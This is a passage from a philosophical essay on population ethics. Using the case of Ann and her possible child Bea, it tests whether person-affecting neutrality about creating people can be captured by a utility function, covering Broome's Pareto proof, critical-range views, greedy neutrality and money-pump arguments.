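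The corrective reward gives Ann a present-people view in which the list of people who count grows as new people come to exist, and it removes any motive to cause or prevent that growth. This is the closest of the four to Narveson's slogan, because Ann is neutral about making Bea but in favour of making her happy once she exists.

### A child with a miserable life

In a fourth outcome, (10, −5), Bea suffers so much that her life is not worth living. The fixed list also assigns this outcome a value of 10, so Ann may create a child who will suffer terribly just as freely as she may create a happy one.

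The corrective reward has the same fault. Ann's new goal would give her 10 − 5 = 5, so the reward is +5, which offsets the child's misery and brings the total to 10. Ann therefore has no reason to avoid creating Bea. Yet once Bea is born, Ann would give up 4 units of her own welfare to raise Bea's from −5 to 0, since (6, 0) totals 6 and (10, −5) totals only 5.

Most people attracted to person-affecting views reject this. They accept the procreation asymmetry, which Narveson discussed in 1967 and Jeff McMahan later named. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) examines a version in which adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse in that respect, but adding a life well worth living does not make it better.

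No default policy can produce the asymmetry. The same q multiplies Bea's welfare whether it is −5 or 8, so the function can penalise the miserable life only if q is above 0, and then it also rewards the happy one. The asymmetry has to go in as a separate term:

U = Ann + min(Bea, 0)

Here min(Bea, 0) is Bea's welfare if it is negative, and 0 if it is positive or if she never exists. The total is still 10 if Ann has no child or if Bea's welfare is 3 or 8, but it is 5 if Bea's welfare is −5. A similar change would repair the corrective reward, which would then cancel the expected gain from a happy child but not the expected loss from a miserable one.

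This is easy to write down but harder to justify. The function now ranks (10, −5) below (10, none), although Ann is equally well off in both. Leaving Bea off the list had avoided comparing her existence with her non-existence, and the new term brings that comparison back for bad lives only. Greaves describes a similar move among theorists who want to minimise harm. They can capture the asymmetry by treating non-existence like a welfare of zero, so that a miserable person is harmed by existing.

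Narveson argued that the two cases differ because a miserable child would have a justified complaint about her creation, whereas a happy child who is never created can't complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that if creating a miserable child gives her a reason to complain, creating a happy child gives her a reason to be grateful. Narveson's argument needs a further explanation of why the complaint matters and the gratitude doesn't.

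The new term also causes trouble when Ann doesn't know how Bea's life will go. Suppose Bea would have a 90 per cent chance of living at 8 and a 10 per cent chance of living at −5. Her expected welfare is positive, at 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7. But the function gives weight only to the bad result, so having her scores 9.5 on average and having no child scores 10. Any real child has some chance of a terrible life, so the function would rank having almost any child below having none unless someone else benefited.

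Ann could instead apply the limit to Bea's expected welfare, which is 6.7. Since this is positive, having Bea would tie with having no child. But no utility function over outcomes can produce that tie by ordinary averaging. If Bea at 8 scores 10 and Bea at −5 scores 5, a gamble between them must score less than 10. The repaired corrective reward does produce the tie, because its payment already depends on what Ann expects.

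Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, addresses this general problem of fitting the asymmetry into a complete theory that also treats uncertainty plausibly. The paper sets out several such theories, based on different answers to the main questions. It also has to deal with the fact that "ought to choose A over B" can be intransitive, since no single utility function could represent an intransitive relation.

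With a large population, the same arithmetic seems to favour human extinction. If a future generation contained 99 people at 8 for every one at −5, the function would subtract 5 for every hundred people and add nothing for the other 99. Mogensen argues that the asymmetry doesn't make extinction desirable, and that the argument that it does rests on a misunderstanding of the kind of neutrality involved in adding good lives. That defence may not work for Ann's function, because in it a good life adds exactly 0 and so can't offset anything.

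For a single choice at a single moment, though, the function Krueger asked for exists. Ann's welfare plus min(Bea, 0) gives each of the four outcomes one number, so it ranks them completely and transitively. It expresses the present-people view with an exception for miserable lives, and creating Bea is neutral under it whenever her life would be worth living.

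## Improving the life of a child who is not counted: the Pareto objection

Suppose Ann, whose lifetime welfare is 10, is pregnant with Bea, and a free vitamin would raise Bea's lifetime welfare from 3 to 8 without affecting Ann's. If Bea counts only from birth, Ann's welfare plus min(Bea's welfare, 0) is 10 whether or not Ann takes the vitamin. The function therefore gives Ann no reason to take it.

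The first difficulty that Krueger's respondent raised is that the function gives (10, 3) and (10, 8) the same value, although the Pareto principle ranks (10, 8) higher.

If the vitamin tastes slightly unpleasant and lowers Ann's welfare to 9.99, the function gives a higher score to not taking it. Pareto no longer applies, because Ann is worse off, but hardly anyone would think that a bad taste matters more than five units of her daughter's welfare. The min term counts Bea's welfare only when it is below zero. If the vitamin raised Bea from −5 to −1 and Ann stayed at 10, the score would rise from 5 to 9.

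The necessary-people view gets the vitamin case right if the birth is already certain, but not if Ann can still choose to have no child. Greaves criticises the view with a case of this kind, in which one person exists in all three outcomes and another in only two. For example, Ann might choose between no child, (10, 3) and (9, 8), with Ann's welfare listed first. The view counts only Ann, so it ranks (10, 3) above (9, 8), although Bea is five units worse off and Ann only one unit better off. Without the childless option, both people count, and the view ranks (9, 8) higher because its total is 17 rather than 13.

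### Burying toxic waste

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, asked Greaves about a similar case, a child who will almost certainly exist but isn't alive yet. She replied with another example. Suppose we can bury toxic waste in one of two ways. One will cause no problems in 1,000 years, and the other will condemn everyone alive then to pain and torture. If only present people matter, neither way is better than the other, a conclusion she called "completely crazy". She compared the view to discounting, which gives future welfare less weight than present welfare. The present-people view is the most extreme version of discounting because it gives future welfare no weight.

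The exception for miserable lives would let Ann's function avoid this result, since lives of torture fall below zero. But if the careless method left everyone at 3 when they could have been at 8, the function would again be indifferent.

The waste example isn't strictly a violation of Pareto, though. Small events affect who is conceived, so after 1,000 years the two methods would almost certainly lead to entirely different populations, which the same-people principle doesn't compare. The example is an objection to ignoring future people in general. The vitamin case tests Pareto more cleanly because Bea is the same person either way.

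### Broome's proof

Just before the waste example, Greaves had stated her own Pareto argument against a different claim, that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Adding a person to an outcome A at welfare 100 gives B1, and adding the same person at welfare 50 gives B2, with everyone else left as they were. The claim implies that B1 and B2 are each exactly as good as A, and so exactly as good as each other, but B1 is better than B2 by Pareto.

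The argument goes back to John Broome. In an early version, in Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), a couple's child would live at level 1 or level 2. Broome developed it in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). Cullity (2005), in a review also titled *Weighing Lives*, illustrates the book's argument with three people at 10 and a possible fourth, who would live at 10 or at 1. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives a short version that carries over directly to Ann and Bea:

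1. No child is exactly as good as Bea at 3.
2. No child is exactly as good as Bea at 8.
3. "Exactly as good as" is transitive, so Bea at 3 is exactly as good as Bea at 8.
4. By Pareto, Bea at 8 is better than Bea at 3.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Greaves accordingly calls the principle behind lines 1 and 2 "all but self-contradictory".

For a utility function, the first two lines amount to

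U(10, 3) = U(10, none) = U(10, 8)

whereas Pareto requires U(10, 8) to be larger than U(10, 3). It makes no difference how anyone arrived at U. No utility function, whether it comes from an indifference method or from anywhere else, can treat creation as exactly neutral at two welfare levels and also respect Pareto.

Ann's function avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy line 4. This may not trouble someone who thinks a utility function only represents a decision-maker's tastes, but anyone who wants it to express a moral view has to explain why Bea's five extra units don't make the outcome better.

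All the constructions that are neutral about both of Bea's possible lives have this fault, including the corrective reward before the birth. The default-policy function, Ann + q × Bea, respects Pareto whenever q is above 0, but it then favours having Bea. A very small q makes Ann almost neutral about creating Bea, but it also makes her almost indifferent to how Bea's life goes. With q at 0.01, the three outcomes score 10, 10.03 and 10.08, so Ann would give up less than 0.08 units of her own welfare to have Bea at 8, and less than 0.05 to raise Bea from 3 to 8.

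One might instead reject line 3. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that different considerations can be relevant to different comparisons, so "better than" need not be transitive. In his half of the exchange with Morton, Broome replies that "better" is the comparative of "good", and that the comparative of any property is transitive. "To the left of" is not transitive around a dinner table, but there is no property of leftness that one diner has more of than another. Even if Temkin is right, Krueger cannot use his answer, because the ranking given by a utility function is transitive by definition.

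### One neutral level

The proof still allows a single neutral level, which could depend on how many other people exist and how well off they are. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, argues that a complete ranking must have one. It would be very implausible to hold that no child is better than Bea at every level of welfare, or worse than Bea at every level. So somewhere on the scale the ranking has to switch, and at the switch the two are equally good. (The argument also assumes that the ranking has no sudden jumps.)

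Say the neutral level is 5. The function is then Ann's welfare plus the amount by which Bea's exceeds 5:

U = Ann + (Bea − 5) if Bea exists, and U = Ann if she doesn't

Having no child scores 10, having Bea at 3 scores 8, and having Bea at 8 scores 13. These scores respect Pareto, but Ann should now give up almost 3 units of her own welfare to have Bea at 8, and almost 2 to avoid having her at 3. Economists call a theory of this form critical-level utilitarianism.

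Broome found both results hard to accept. Intuitively, existing people needn't make sacrifices to create someone, and they shouldn't make sacrifices to prevent a modestly good life either. Moving the neutral level up or down eases one problem but worsens the other. In 1996 he took this as a reason to reject completeness, which let him keep neutrality as an incomplete ranking but meant giving up the single utility function. By 2005 he had concluded that neutrality should be rejected too, at least as a claim about goodness.

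### What the principle leaves open

The same-people version of Pareto used in the proof does not rank either of Bea's lives against having no child. It is therefore not a disguised way of saying that more happy people are better, which a person-affecting theorist could fairly refuse to accept.

*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows why this restriction matters. Rabinowicz believes that existing can be better for Bea than never existing. If so, a Pareto principle that also covered outcomes with different people would rank (10, 3) above (10, none), and that ranking alone would make neutrality false.

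Person-affecting theorists have principled reasons to reject this stronger principle. Some deny that existing can be better for Bea than never existing. Rabinowicz, who defends neutrality against Broome, holds that a life like Bea's can be good for the person living it without making the world better. He still accepts the same-people principle.

The principle also allows a broad idea of welfare. As Broome uses the term, a person's well-being includes more than how she feels. Unjust treatment, for instance, makes her life worse even if she doesn't resent it. Pointing out that justice to Bea matters as well as her happiness therefore isn't enough to reject Pareto, since the well-being levels of 3 and 8 already include justice.

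### Restricting Pareto to counted people

A defender of the fixed list could restrict Pareto to counted people, so that an outcome is better if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none. With only Ann on the list, this restricted principle doesn't rank (10, 8) above (10, 3), so the contradiction disappears.

Any list of counted people passes a Pareto test restricted to the people on it. For example, a function that counted only people born on a Tuesday would satisfy a Pareto principle restricted to those people. The defender therefore needs an independent reason for leaving Bea off the list.

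The economist Partha Dasgupta's theory suggests one. He holds that members of a community have special claims on one another, and that people who don't yet exist are outsiders. Each population therefore has its own ranking, in which its members' welfare has full weight and outsiders' welfare has a weight t between 0 and 1. For Ann, this gives

U = Ann + t × Bea

This has the same form as the default-policy function, with t in place of q. Dasgupta doesn't accept neutrality, but his theory implies it if t is 0.

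Broome objects that a community can't plausibly give outsiders no weight, though it may perhaps give them less than its own members. He also thinks the comparison with outsiders is a mistake, because an outsider has an interest in joining the community that its members might override, whereas a child who may never exist has no interest in being created.

The defender can use that second objection to explain why Bea's welfare gives Ann no reason to create her, but not why Ann may ignore Bea's welfare when choosing between (10, 3) and (10, 8). Bea exists in both outcomes and is better off in the second. The best reason for leaving her off the list applies only to whether she will exist.

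### Better for her, if she exists

Most people think that it doesn't matter whether Ann has Bea, but that if she does, Bea's life should go as well as possible. Broome tried to state this conditional verdict in terms of goodness and concluded that he couldn't. He compares it with wanting the sea to be smooth next week if he crosses the Channel. He prefers a smooth crossing to a rough one, and if he stays at home he doesn't care about the sea. This preference still affects whether he should go, because if he is indifferent between staying at home and a rough crossing, he must prefer a smooth crossing to staying at home. Similarly, if having no child is exactly as good as having Bea at 3, having Bea at 8 must be better than having no child.

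The defender could reply that the function was meant to represent only what Ann has reason to do, not which outcome is better overall. This doesn't help as long as a utility function represents those reasons. If we replace "exactly as good as" in the proof with "supported by exactly as much reason as", the contradiction returns, provided that Ann has more reason to choose Bea at 8 than Bea at 3. Most people who are neutral about creating Bea would agree that she does.

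The reply becomes more promising if Ann gives up the utility function and follows a rule about what she may choose from each set of options.

| Options open to Ann | What she may choose |
|---|---|
| No child, Bea at 3 | Either |
| No child, Bea at 8 | Either |
| Bea at 3, Bea at 8 | Bea at 8 |
| All three | No child or Bea at 8 |

This captures the conditional verdict exactly. But Ann could not reach that verdict by maximizing any single utility function. The first two rows would require all three outcomes to have the same score, while the third would require Bea at 8 to score higher than Bea at 3.

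Dasgupta's theory generates these choices if t is 0. It first compares outcomes that contain the same people, using those people's ranking, and this eliminates Bea at 3 in favor of Bea at 8. Ann then compares the remaining outcomes by her own ranking, on which no child and Bea at 8 tie. Broome grants that this fits intuition well here, but he doubts that the procedure has a good justification. In the first stage Ann has to follow a ranking that counts Bea, even though her own ranking doesn't. He asks what "better relative to Ann" means if Ann can't use her own ranking to decide what to choose.

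In a harder case, parents with one child are considering a second. They can stop at one child, who will live at 5, or have a second and divide their resources unequally, giving (6, 1), or equally, giving (4, 4). If the second child's existence is neutral, (6, 1) is better than stopping because the first child gains, and stopping is better than (4, 4) because the first child would lose. But (4, 4) seems better than (6, 1), since it has a higher total and no inequality. Broome notes that there is no contradiction in saying that the parents ought to make each of these choices when only two options are available. This still leaves unexplained what they should do when all three are available, and why they ought to make these choices if they aren't choosing the better outcome each time. Under Dasgupta's procedure, again with t at 0, they should stop at one.

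Avoiding claims about goodness doesn't remove the general difficulty either. The impossibility theorems of population ethics prove that no ranking can satisfy certain lists of attractive conditions, and Greaves reports that these theorems have close counterparts about what one ought to choose.

Harm-minimising theories come closer to giving Ann a function. They penalise an outcome whenever someone in it is worse off than she could have been. When all three options are open, having no child scores 0, having Bea at 8 scores 0, and having Bea at 3 scores −5. If Bea at 8 is not an option, having Bea at 3 also scores 0. These scores reproduce every row of the table, but they use a different function for each set of options.

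They also give a good life a negative score when a slightly better one is possible. If Ann could give Bea a life at 9, giving her a life at 8 would score −1, and having no child would be better. Greaves cites this as an objection. She told Wiblin and Harris that the best person-affecting theory she had seen was Christopher Meacham's, which develops the harm-minimising approach, but that Meacham wasn't really convinced by it.

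Broome suggests another way to keep part of the intuition. Perhaps having a child would make the world better, but the couple have no moral responsibility to improve it in that way. Ann could then accept the classical utilitarian scores of 10, 13 and 18 as a ranking of outcomes while remaining free to have no child. The utility function wouldn't have to be neutral about Bea, because Ann's freedom would come from a limit on what morality can require of her.

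## A range of lives that add neither good nor bad: many functions in place of one

Broome's proof depends on reading "neutral" as "exactly as good as", which is a transitive relation, unlike "neither better nor worse". Ann can therefore hold that each of Bea's lives is neither better nor worse than no child, and still hold that Bea at 8 is better than Bea at 3.

For this to work, "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equal". Broome illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and leaving to join the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice was better, but they weren't equally good either. If they had been, any small advantage would have made one of them better, yet an offer to pay the student's fare to England would hardly have made leaving the better choice. Broome calls such options incommensurate, and a ranking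 that contains them is incomplete.

### One function for each neutral level

A single neutral level of 5 made Bea at 3 worse than no child and Bea at 8 better. The critical-range view uses every level in some range instead. Let c be any number from 0 to 10, and for each c let

U_c = the sum of (welfare − c) over everyone who ever exists

One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher on every one of these functions.

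| Outcome | U_c | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 − c | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Bea at 3 | 13 − 2c | 13 | 3 | −7 |
| Bea at 8 | 18 − 2c | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Bea at −5 | 5 − 2c | 5 | −5 | −15 |

Bea at 8 is better than Bea at 3 by 5 units for every value of c, as Pareto requires. The difference between Bea at 8 and no child is 8 − c, which is positive when c is below 8 and negative when c is above it, so the view can't rank them. The same is true of Bea at 3, where the difference is 3 − c. If Ann would be at 10.1 instead of 10 without a child, the difference for Bea at 8 becomes 7.9 − c. This is still positive for some values of c and negative for others, so the view still can't rank them.

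Every function ranks the miserable life below no child, so the asymmetry needs no separate term. Risk is also less of a problem. Suppose Bea has a 90 per cent chance of living at 8 and a 10 per cent chance of living at −5. Ann's earlier function ranked this gamble below no child. Now the expected difference is 6.7 − c, whose sign depends on c, so Ann may have the child or not.

These functions also give the right answer in the toxic waste case. They do not depend on people's identities, so if the careless method leaves a future population at 3 and the safe one leaves an equally large population at 8, the safe method is better even if the two populations have no members in common. Some philosophers, including David Heyd, have defended a much more radical incompleteness, on which outcomes with different people are never comparable. Greaves objects that the outcomes would then be incomparable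 even if adding one person turned everybody else's life from bliss into hell. On the critical-range view, a loss that large makes the outcome worse for every c.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the idea in 1992, after Broome had criticised their theory for relying on a single critical level. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) traces this history and shows that two definitions often treated as equivalent give different answers at the ends of the range. If Bea would live at exactly 10, the top of the range, having her scores the same as having no child on the function with c = 10 and higher on all the others. A rule that requires a higher score on every function leaves the two outcomes unranked. A rule that requires only a score at least as high on every function makes having Bea better.

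They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the neutral levels can't have gaps between them. Suppose 3 and 8 are neutral but a life at 5 makes things better. Then a life at 8, which is better still, would also make things better, so 8 wouldn't be neutral. Nor can a life at 5 make things worse, because then a life at 3 would too, and 3 wouldn't be neutral.

Neutrality stops above the top of the range. Creating Bea at 12 is better on every function than creating no one, so creating an extremely happy person is an improvement, contrary to Narveson's slogan. Broome allows that the neutral range might extend upwards without limit, but then a single birth could cancel any benefit to existing people. If a medical discovery raised Ann from 10 to 1,000 and also led to Bea's birth at 8, the difference would be 998 − c, which would be negative on the functions where c exceeds 998.

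### Why an extra life should be incommensurate

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome raised three objections to the neutral range, and Rabinowicz answers each. One is that incommensurateness looks ad hoc here. Sartre's student faced a clash between two values, love for his mother and loyalty to his country. There is no such clash between (10, none) and (10, 8), since the second contains more of whatever makes lives valuable.

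Rabinowicz replies that for one outcome to be "better" than another means that we ought to prefer it. If we may prefer either, they are "on a par", which is one way of being incommensurate. Each c from 0 to 10 then stands for a permissible set of preferences about population. For example, some people would welcome any new life above 2, and others only lives above 7. Rabinowicz finds it "counter-intuitively dogmatic" to insist that only one of these attitudes is right. He also permits more cautious preferences, which correspond to an interval of values of c and leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

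This explains incommensurateness without a clash of values, but it relies on the claim that several thresholds are permissible. Someone who thinks we ought to prefer an outcome because it is better, and not the other way round, will still want to know what makes those thresholds permissible. Qizilbash (2017) distinguishes Rabinowicz's kind of defence from another parity view, on which the outcomes are roughly equal.

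Broome's second objection concerns vagueness, since the top of the range is unlikely to be sharp. Suppose it is unclear whether 10 falls inside the range, but clear that 8 does. Then it is unclear whether (10, 10) is better than no child. But (10, 10) clearly isn't worse than no child, because it is better than (10, 8), which clearly isn't worse. Broome holds that this is impossible, because if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first. He concludes that no level can be clearly inside the range.

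Rabinowicz answers with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that one has greater rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether she is the better philosopher, but she clearly isn't the worse one. An extra life near the top of the range fits the same pattern, since the only question is whether it counts as an improvement. Rabinowicz reports that Broome acknowledged the force of Carlson's criticism in a footnote.

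Broome's own theory uses much the same functions in a different way. He thinks there is one neutral level, but that it is vague where it lies. On his theory it is indeterminate whether Bea at 8 is better than no child, whereas on Rabinowicz's it is false. Broome grants that practical choices are equally hard on both theories.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome considers the third objection the most serious. Suppose having Bea would cost Ann 5 units of welfare, so that the outcome is (5, 8). This outcome scores 13 − 2c and having no child scores 10 − c, so the difference is 3 − c. Having Bea therefore scores 3 higher at c = 0 and 7 lower at c = 10. So the view doesn't imply that (5, 8) is worse than having no child, even though Ann loses half her welfare and Bea's birth was supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should add up to a bad change. Broome calls this sort of neutrality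 greedy because it keeps the harm to Ann from making the outcome worse.

It can also prevent a benefit to an existing person from making the outcome better. If having Bea at 3 would raise Ann from 10 to 15, the difference is 8 − c, so the outcome isn't better than having no child. The fixed list gets both cases right by person-affecting standards.

Greediness doesn't come from adding up welfare. Since 1 is inside the neutral range, (10, 1) is not worse than no child. Most people would agree that (5, 8) is better than (10, 1), because Bea gains more than Ann loses and they end up closer to equal. So (5, 8) can't be worse than no child either. If it were, no child would also be better than (10, 1), which contradicts the first step. Any transitive ranking implies this conclusion if its neutral range includes 1 and it puts (5, 8) above (10, 1).

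One child at 8 can cancel a loss to Ann of almost 8 units, two children can cancel almost 16, and enough children can cancel any loss. Broome's example is global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change who has children, and each extra person may start a line of descendants. If all those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming isn't bad. Broome finds this absurd and therefore gives up the neutral range.

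Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, takes the point further. With the range used here, we can compare a population of ten people in torment at −100 with one of ten people at 100 and 223 others at 1, whose lives are mildly happy and contain nothing bad. The function with c = 10 gives the tormented population −1,100 and the happy one −1,107, so on this view the happy population is not better.

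Rabinowicz concedes a related problem with miserable lives. In Ann's case, having one child at −5 would not be worse than having ten children at 8, because at c = 10 the single child subtracts 15 and the ten together subtract 20. He suggests redrawing the range so that it covers only lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. But then every life worth living, including Bea's at 3, would improve the world, which the neutral range was meant to avoid.

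Rabinowicz's main reply to the greediness objection is that it confuses two meanings of "neutral". A change might be neutral because it leaves the value of the world exactly the same, in which case combining it with a harm should still make the world worse. Or it might be neutral only in that it makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding Bea is neutral in the second sense, which allows it to cancel other changes. Thornley lists Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson alongside Rabinowicz as philosophers who accept greediness.

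The distinction is sound and shows that the neutral range isn't contradictory, but it helps the person-affecting view less. Narveson's slogan appealed partly because it let Ann ignore the value of Bea's life when deciding whether to have her, and consider only what happens to people who exist anyway. Neutrality in the second sense doesn't let her do that.

Rabinowicz also argues that Broome is no better off. Suppose a disaster reduces two people from 30 and 40 to 3 each and adds a hundred people at 3. With a neutral level of 1, the world scores 68 before the disaster and 204 after it. With a neutral level of 3, it scores 64 before and 0 after. If it is vague which level is correct, it is also vague whether the disaster made things worse. Broome accepts this, and in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000) he had already said that a very vague neutral level has "incredible implications".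 He replies that he no longer claims adding people is neutral, so he doesn't have to explain why a neutral change cancels a harm.

Thornley prefers to explain the incompleteness by imprecise exchange rates between the goods and bads within a life, which make some lives incommensurable with others. For example, a child may judge neither that a dessert is worth eating a hundred peas for nor that it isn't, and removing one pea may not settle the matter. Critical-range views can't explain this incommensurability between lives, because they always rank two populations of the same size. Thornley claims that imprecise exchange rates avoid the most troubling kinds of greediness, but not every kind.

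Another response keeps the range but adds a second step. *Repugnance and replacement* suggests first ruling out any option that another available option beats on every function, and then choosing the remaining option that is best for the people who will exist in any case. When Ann can choose between no child, (10, 3) and (10, 8), this gives the same verdict as the two-stage procedure based on Dasgupta's theory. If the only way to have Bea is (5, 8), the first step removes nothing, and under the second Ann should not have Bea, so the harm to Ann counts again. But this too is a rule for choosing from a set of options, and its verdict on a pair can change when a third option becomes available.

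### A loss that Ann may choose but need not

An incomplete ranking can also let someone end up worse off through a series of permitted choices. Suppose Ann is at (10, none) and can plan to have Bea by giving up 1 unit, which would lead to (9, 8). The difference is 7 − c, so she may go ahead. Before Bea is conceived, Ann can cancel, but she would recover only half of that unit and end up at (9.5, none). The difference between cancelling and going ahead is c − 7.5, so again she may do either.

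If she makes the plan and then cancels it, she ends up at (9.5, none), which is worse than (10, none) on every function. Yet her ranking permitted both steps, though it required neither, so this case differs from a money pump in which the agent has a positive reason to make every trade.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson claims that compelling arguments of this general kind support both completeness and transitivity. Since Ann can avoid the loss without going against her ranking, the argument needs an extra principle to show that the ranking is irrational, and Gustafsson appeals to precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid reaching a choice that could leave her worse off if reaching it can't leave her better off. Ann's first step breaks this principle because (9, 8) is not better than (10, none), and (9.5, none) is worse.

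The obvious reply is that Ann also makes the later choice. She can plan to have Bea and then not cancel, which leaves her with an outcome no worse than the one she started from. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* argues more broadly that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions. It says that one assumption behind the pump for completeness is probably false. According to *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about the book, Gustafsson himself describes the case against incompleteness as an "almost-money-pump".

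Ann can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down (10, none), she would refuse (9.5, none). Her ranking remains incomplete under this rule. If someone offered her (10.5, none) after she had planned to have Bea, she could accept or refuse it, whereas an agent who thought (9, 8) and (10, none) equally good would have to accept. The drawback is that what Ann may do depends on her past. Someone with the same ranking who had never had the option of (10, none) could choose (9.5, none) over (9, 8), while Ann could not.

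Ann could also pick one value of c and keep to it. Making the plan raises her score only if c is below 7, and cancelling it raises her score only if c is above 7.5, so the two steps can't both raise her score under a single function. But if she settles on c = 5, she has a single neutral level again and is no longer neutral about a range of lives.

So the range reconciles neutrality with Pareto and transitivity only by giving up completeness, and with it the single utility function that Krueger's proposal was meant to provide. The indifference methods play no part in this, because the neutrality comes from differences among the functions. To make Bea at 8 tie with no child, a corrective reward would have to be −8 if c is 0 and +2 if c is 10, so no single reward would work for every function.

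## Trading between futures and choosing which child to have

The critical-range view uses many functions at once, whereas the necessary-people view uses one at a time, and which one it uses depends on Ann's options. It ranks (10, 3) and (10, 8) equally while she can choose to have no child, and ranks (10, 8) higher once a child is certain.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two options compare shouldn't depend on what else is available. Any utility function over outcomes satisfies this principle, so no single one can express the necessary-people view, even for one mother and one possible child.

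The dependence also gives Ann something to manipulate. Suppose motherhood would raise Ann's welfare from 10 to 11, and a fertility clinic will implant the embryo that becomes Bea unless Ann cancels by midnight. After midnight Bea is certain to exist, and Ann must then give up 1 unit to raise Bea from 3 to 8, since (10, 8) totals 18 and (11, 3) totals 14. For a fee of half a unit, the clinic will extend the deadline until the chance to help Bea has passed. Before midnight only Ann's welfare counts, so she pays the fee and ends at (10.5, 3) instead of (10, 8). She never meant to cancel, but she bought the extension because Bea's welfare doesn't count while Ann can still cancel.

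In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, "Bea is a necessary person" is a riggable event. Their policy counterfactual would replace it with an event that Ann can't influence, such as whether Bea would have been certain to exist under some default policy. Ann would then need to pick the default policy, and the necessary-people view doesn't specify which one.

### A round of trades

Ann can also lose money by comparing options two at a time. Rohin Shah described this problem in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, using a possible person called Alice and small sums of money. The same trades work with Ann and Bea. All the trades happen before the clinic implants the embryo, so cancelling means that Bea never exists, not that she dies.

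1. Ann moves from (10, none) to (10, 3) for free. Bea's existence is at stake, so the change is neutral.
2. She pays 1 unit to move from (10, 3) to (9, 8). Bea exists in both outcomes, so her gain of 5 counts, and it outweighs Ann's loss.
3. She receives half a unit to move from (9, 8) to (9.5, none). Bea's existence is at stake again, so only Ann's gain matters.

Ann is now childless, as she was at the start, but half a unit worse off. In Shah's version, the agent receives one cent for the first trade, pays a dollar for the second and receives one cent for the third, for a net loss of 98 cents. The first cent makes the agent strictly prefer to trade, and a bonus of 0.01 would do the same for Ann. She has a reason to make every trade here, whereas on the critical-range view she could make a loss through choices that her ranking permitted but didn't require.

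A compromise doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Ann gives Bea's welfare a tenth of its full weight while Bea's existence is undecided, and full weight when Bea exists in both outcomes. Bea at 8 is then worth 0.8 to Ann in the third trade, so Ann would refuse half a unit. But she would accept 0.9 and finish at 9.9.

An agent that follows one utility function is safe from this, because it accepts a trade only if the new outcome scores at least as high as the old one. No series of such trades can take it from (10, none) to an outcome that scores lower. The outcome it stops at depends on the function.

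| Ranking | (10, none) | (10, 3) | (9, 8) | (9.5, none) | Trade that Ann refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's welfare only | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | Second |
| Total welfare | 10 | 13 | 17 | 9.5 | Third |
| One neutral level, at 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 9.5 | First |

The fixed list avoids Shah's pump because Ann won't pay anything for Bea's sake. If the second trade were free, Ann would be indifferent to it, which violates Pareto as in the vitamin case. Shah's pump and Broome's proof both rest on the judgements that creating Bea is neutral at 3 and at 8, and that 8 is better for her than 3. Broome derives a contradiction from these judgements, whereas Shah puts a price on each comparison and lets the agent act on them in turn.

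### Seeing the later trades coming

A prudent agent would presumably notice where the trades lead and refuse the first. Shah answers that this depends on the agent's decision rule. The argument is aimed at a local rule, which judges each trade without considering later ones, rather than a global rule, which selects an entire plan at once. Shah grants that a global rule could avoid the pump by ignoring happy people unless they exist in every available world, but says it would have other problems.

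One of them shows up in Ann's case. She can refuse every trade or stop after one, two or three, which leaves her at 10, 10, 9 or 9.5 respectively. Since Bea doesn't exist in all four worlds, Ann may choose only the first or second plan. She may therefore have Bea at 3, but she may not give up 1 unit to have her at 8. Here the global rule again amounts to the fixed list.

The remaining option is to keep the local rule but tell the agent what it will do later. Shah isn't sure how to make this work and doesn't "expect great results". Suppose Ann reasons backwards from the last trade. At (9, 8) she would accept half a unit in exchange for not having Bea, so giving up a unit to improve Bea's life would lead to (9.5, none). That is worse for Ann than (10, 3), so she keeps the unit, and if she has Bea at all, Bea lives at 3.

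Without the third trade, Ann would go on from (10, 3) to (9, 8), because Bea is in both outcomes. She foresees this too, and refuses the first trade because (9, 8) is worse for her than having no child. In both cases she avoids the loss by looking ahead, but whether she may have Bea depends on a later offer to cancel that she would never take up.

A commenter objected that the main person-affecting theories all avoid the pump. Someone who counts only present people, or only people who exist in every available world, would refuse the second trade. A harm-minimiser would refuse the first, because Bea at 3 falls short of the 8 she could have had. An actualist could refuse the third, since Bea would then actually exist and her welfare would count. Shah agreed that philosophers mostly defend theories that avoid this pump, and said the post was about people's ordinary intuitions. The pump therefore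 rules out acting on Narveson's slogan one pair of options at a time, but it doesn't rule out any theory on which choices depend on more than two options.

The same commenter also passed on an argument by Tomi Francis that involves no trading. Adapted to Ann's case, it compares (10, none), (10.1, 3) and (10, 8). The second seems better than the first, because Ann gains and Bea has a good life. The third seems better than the second, because Ann loses a little and Bea gains a lot. If "better than" is transitive, (10, 8) is better than having no child, even though the only difference is that Bea exists. The critical-range view denies the first step. A theory in which rankings depend on the available options can also deny it, by holding that (10.1, 3) is no longer better than (10, none) once (10, 8) is available.

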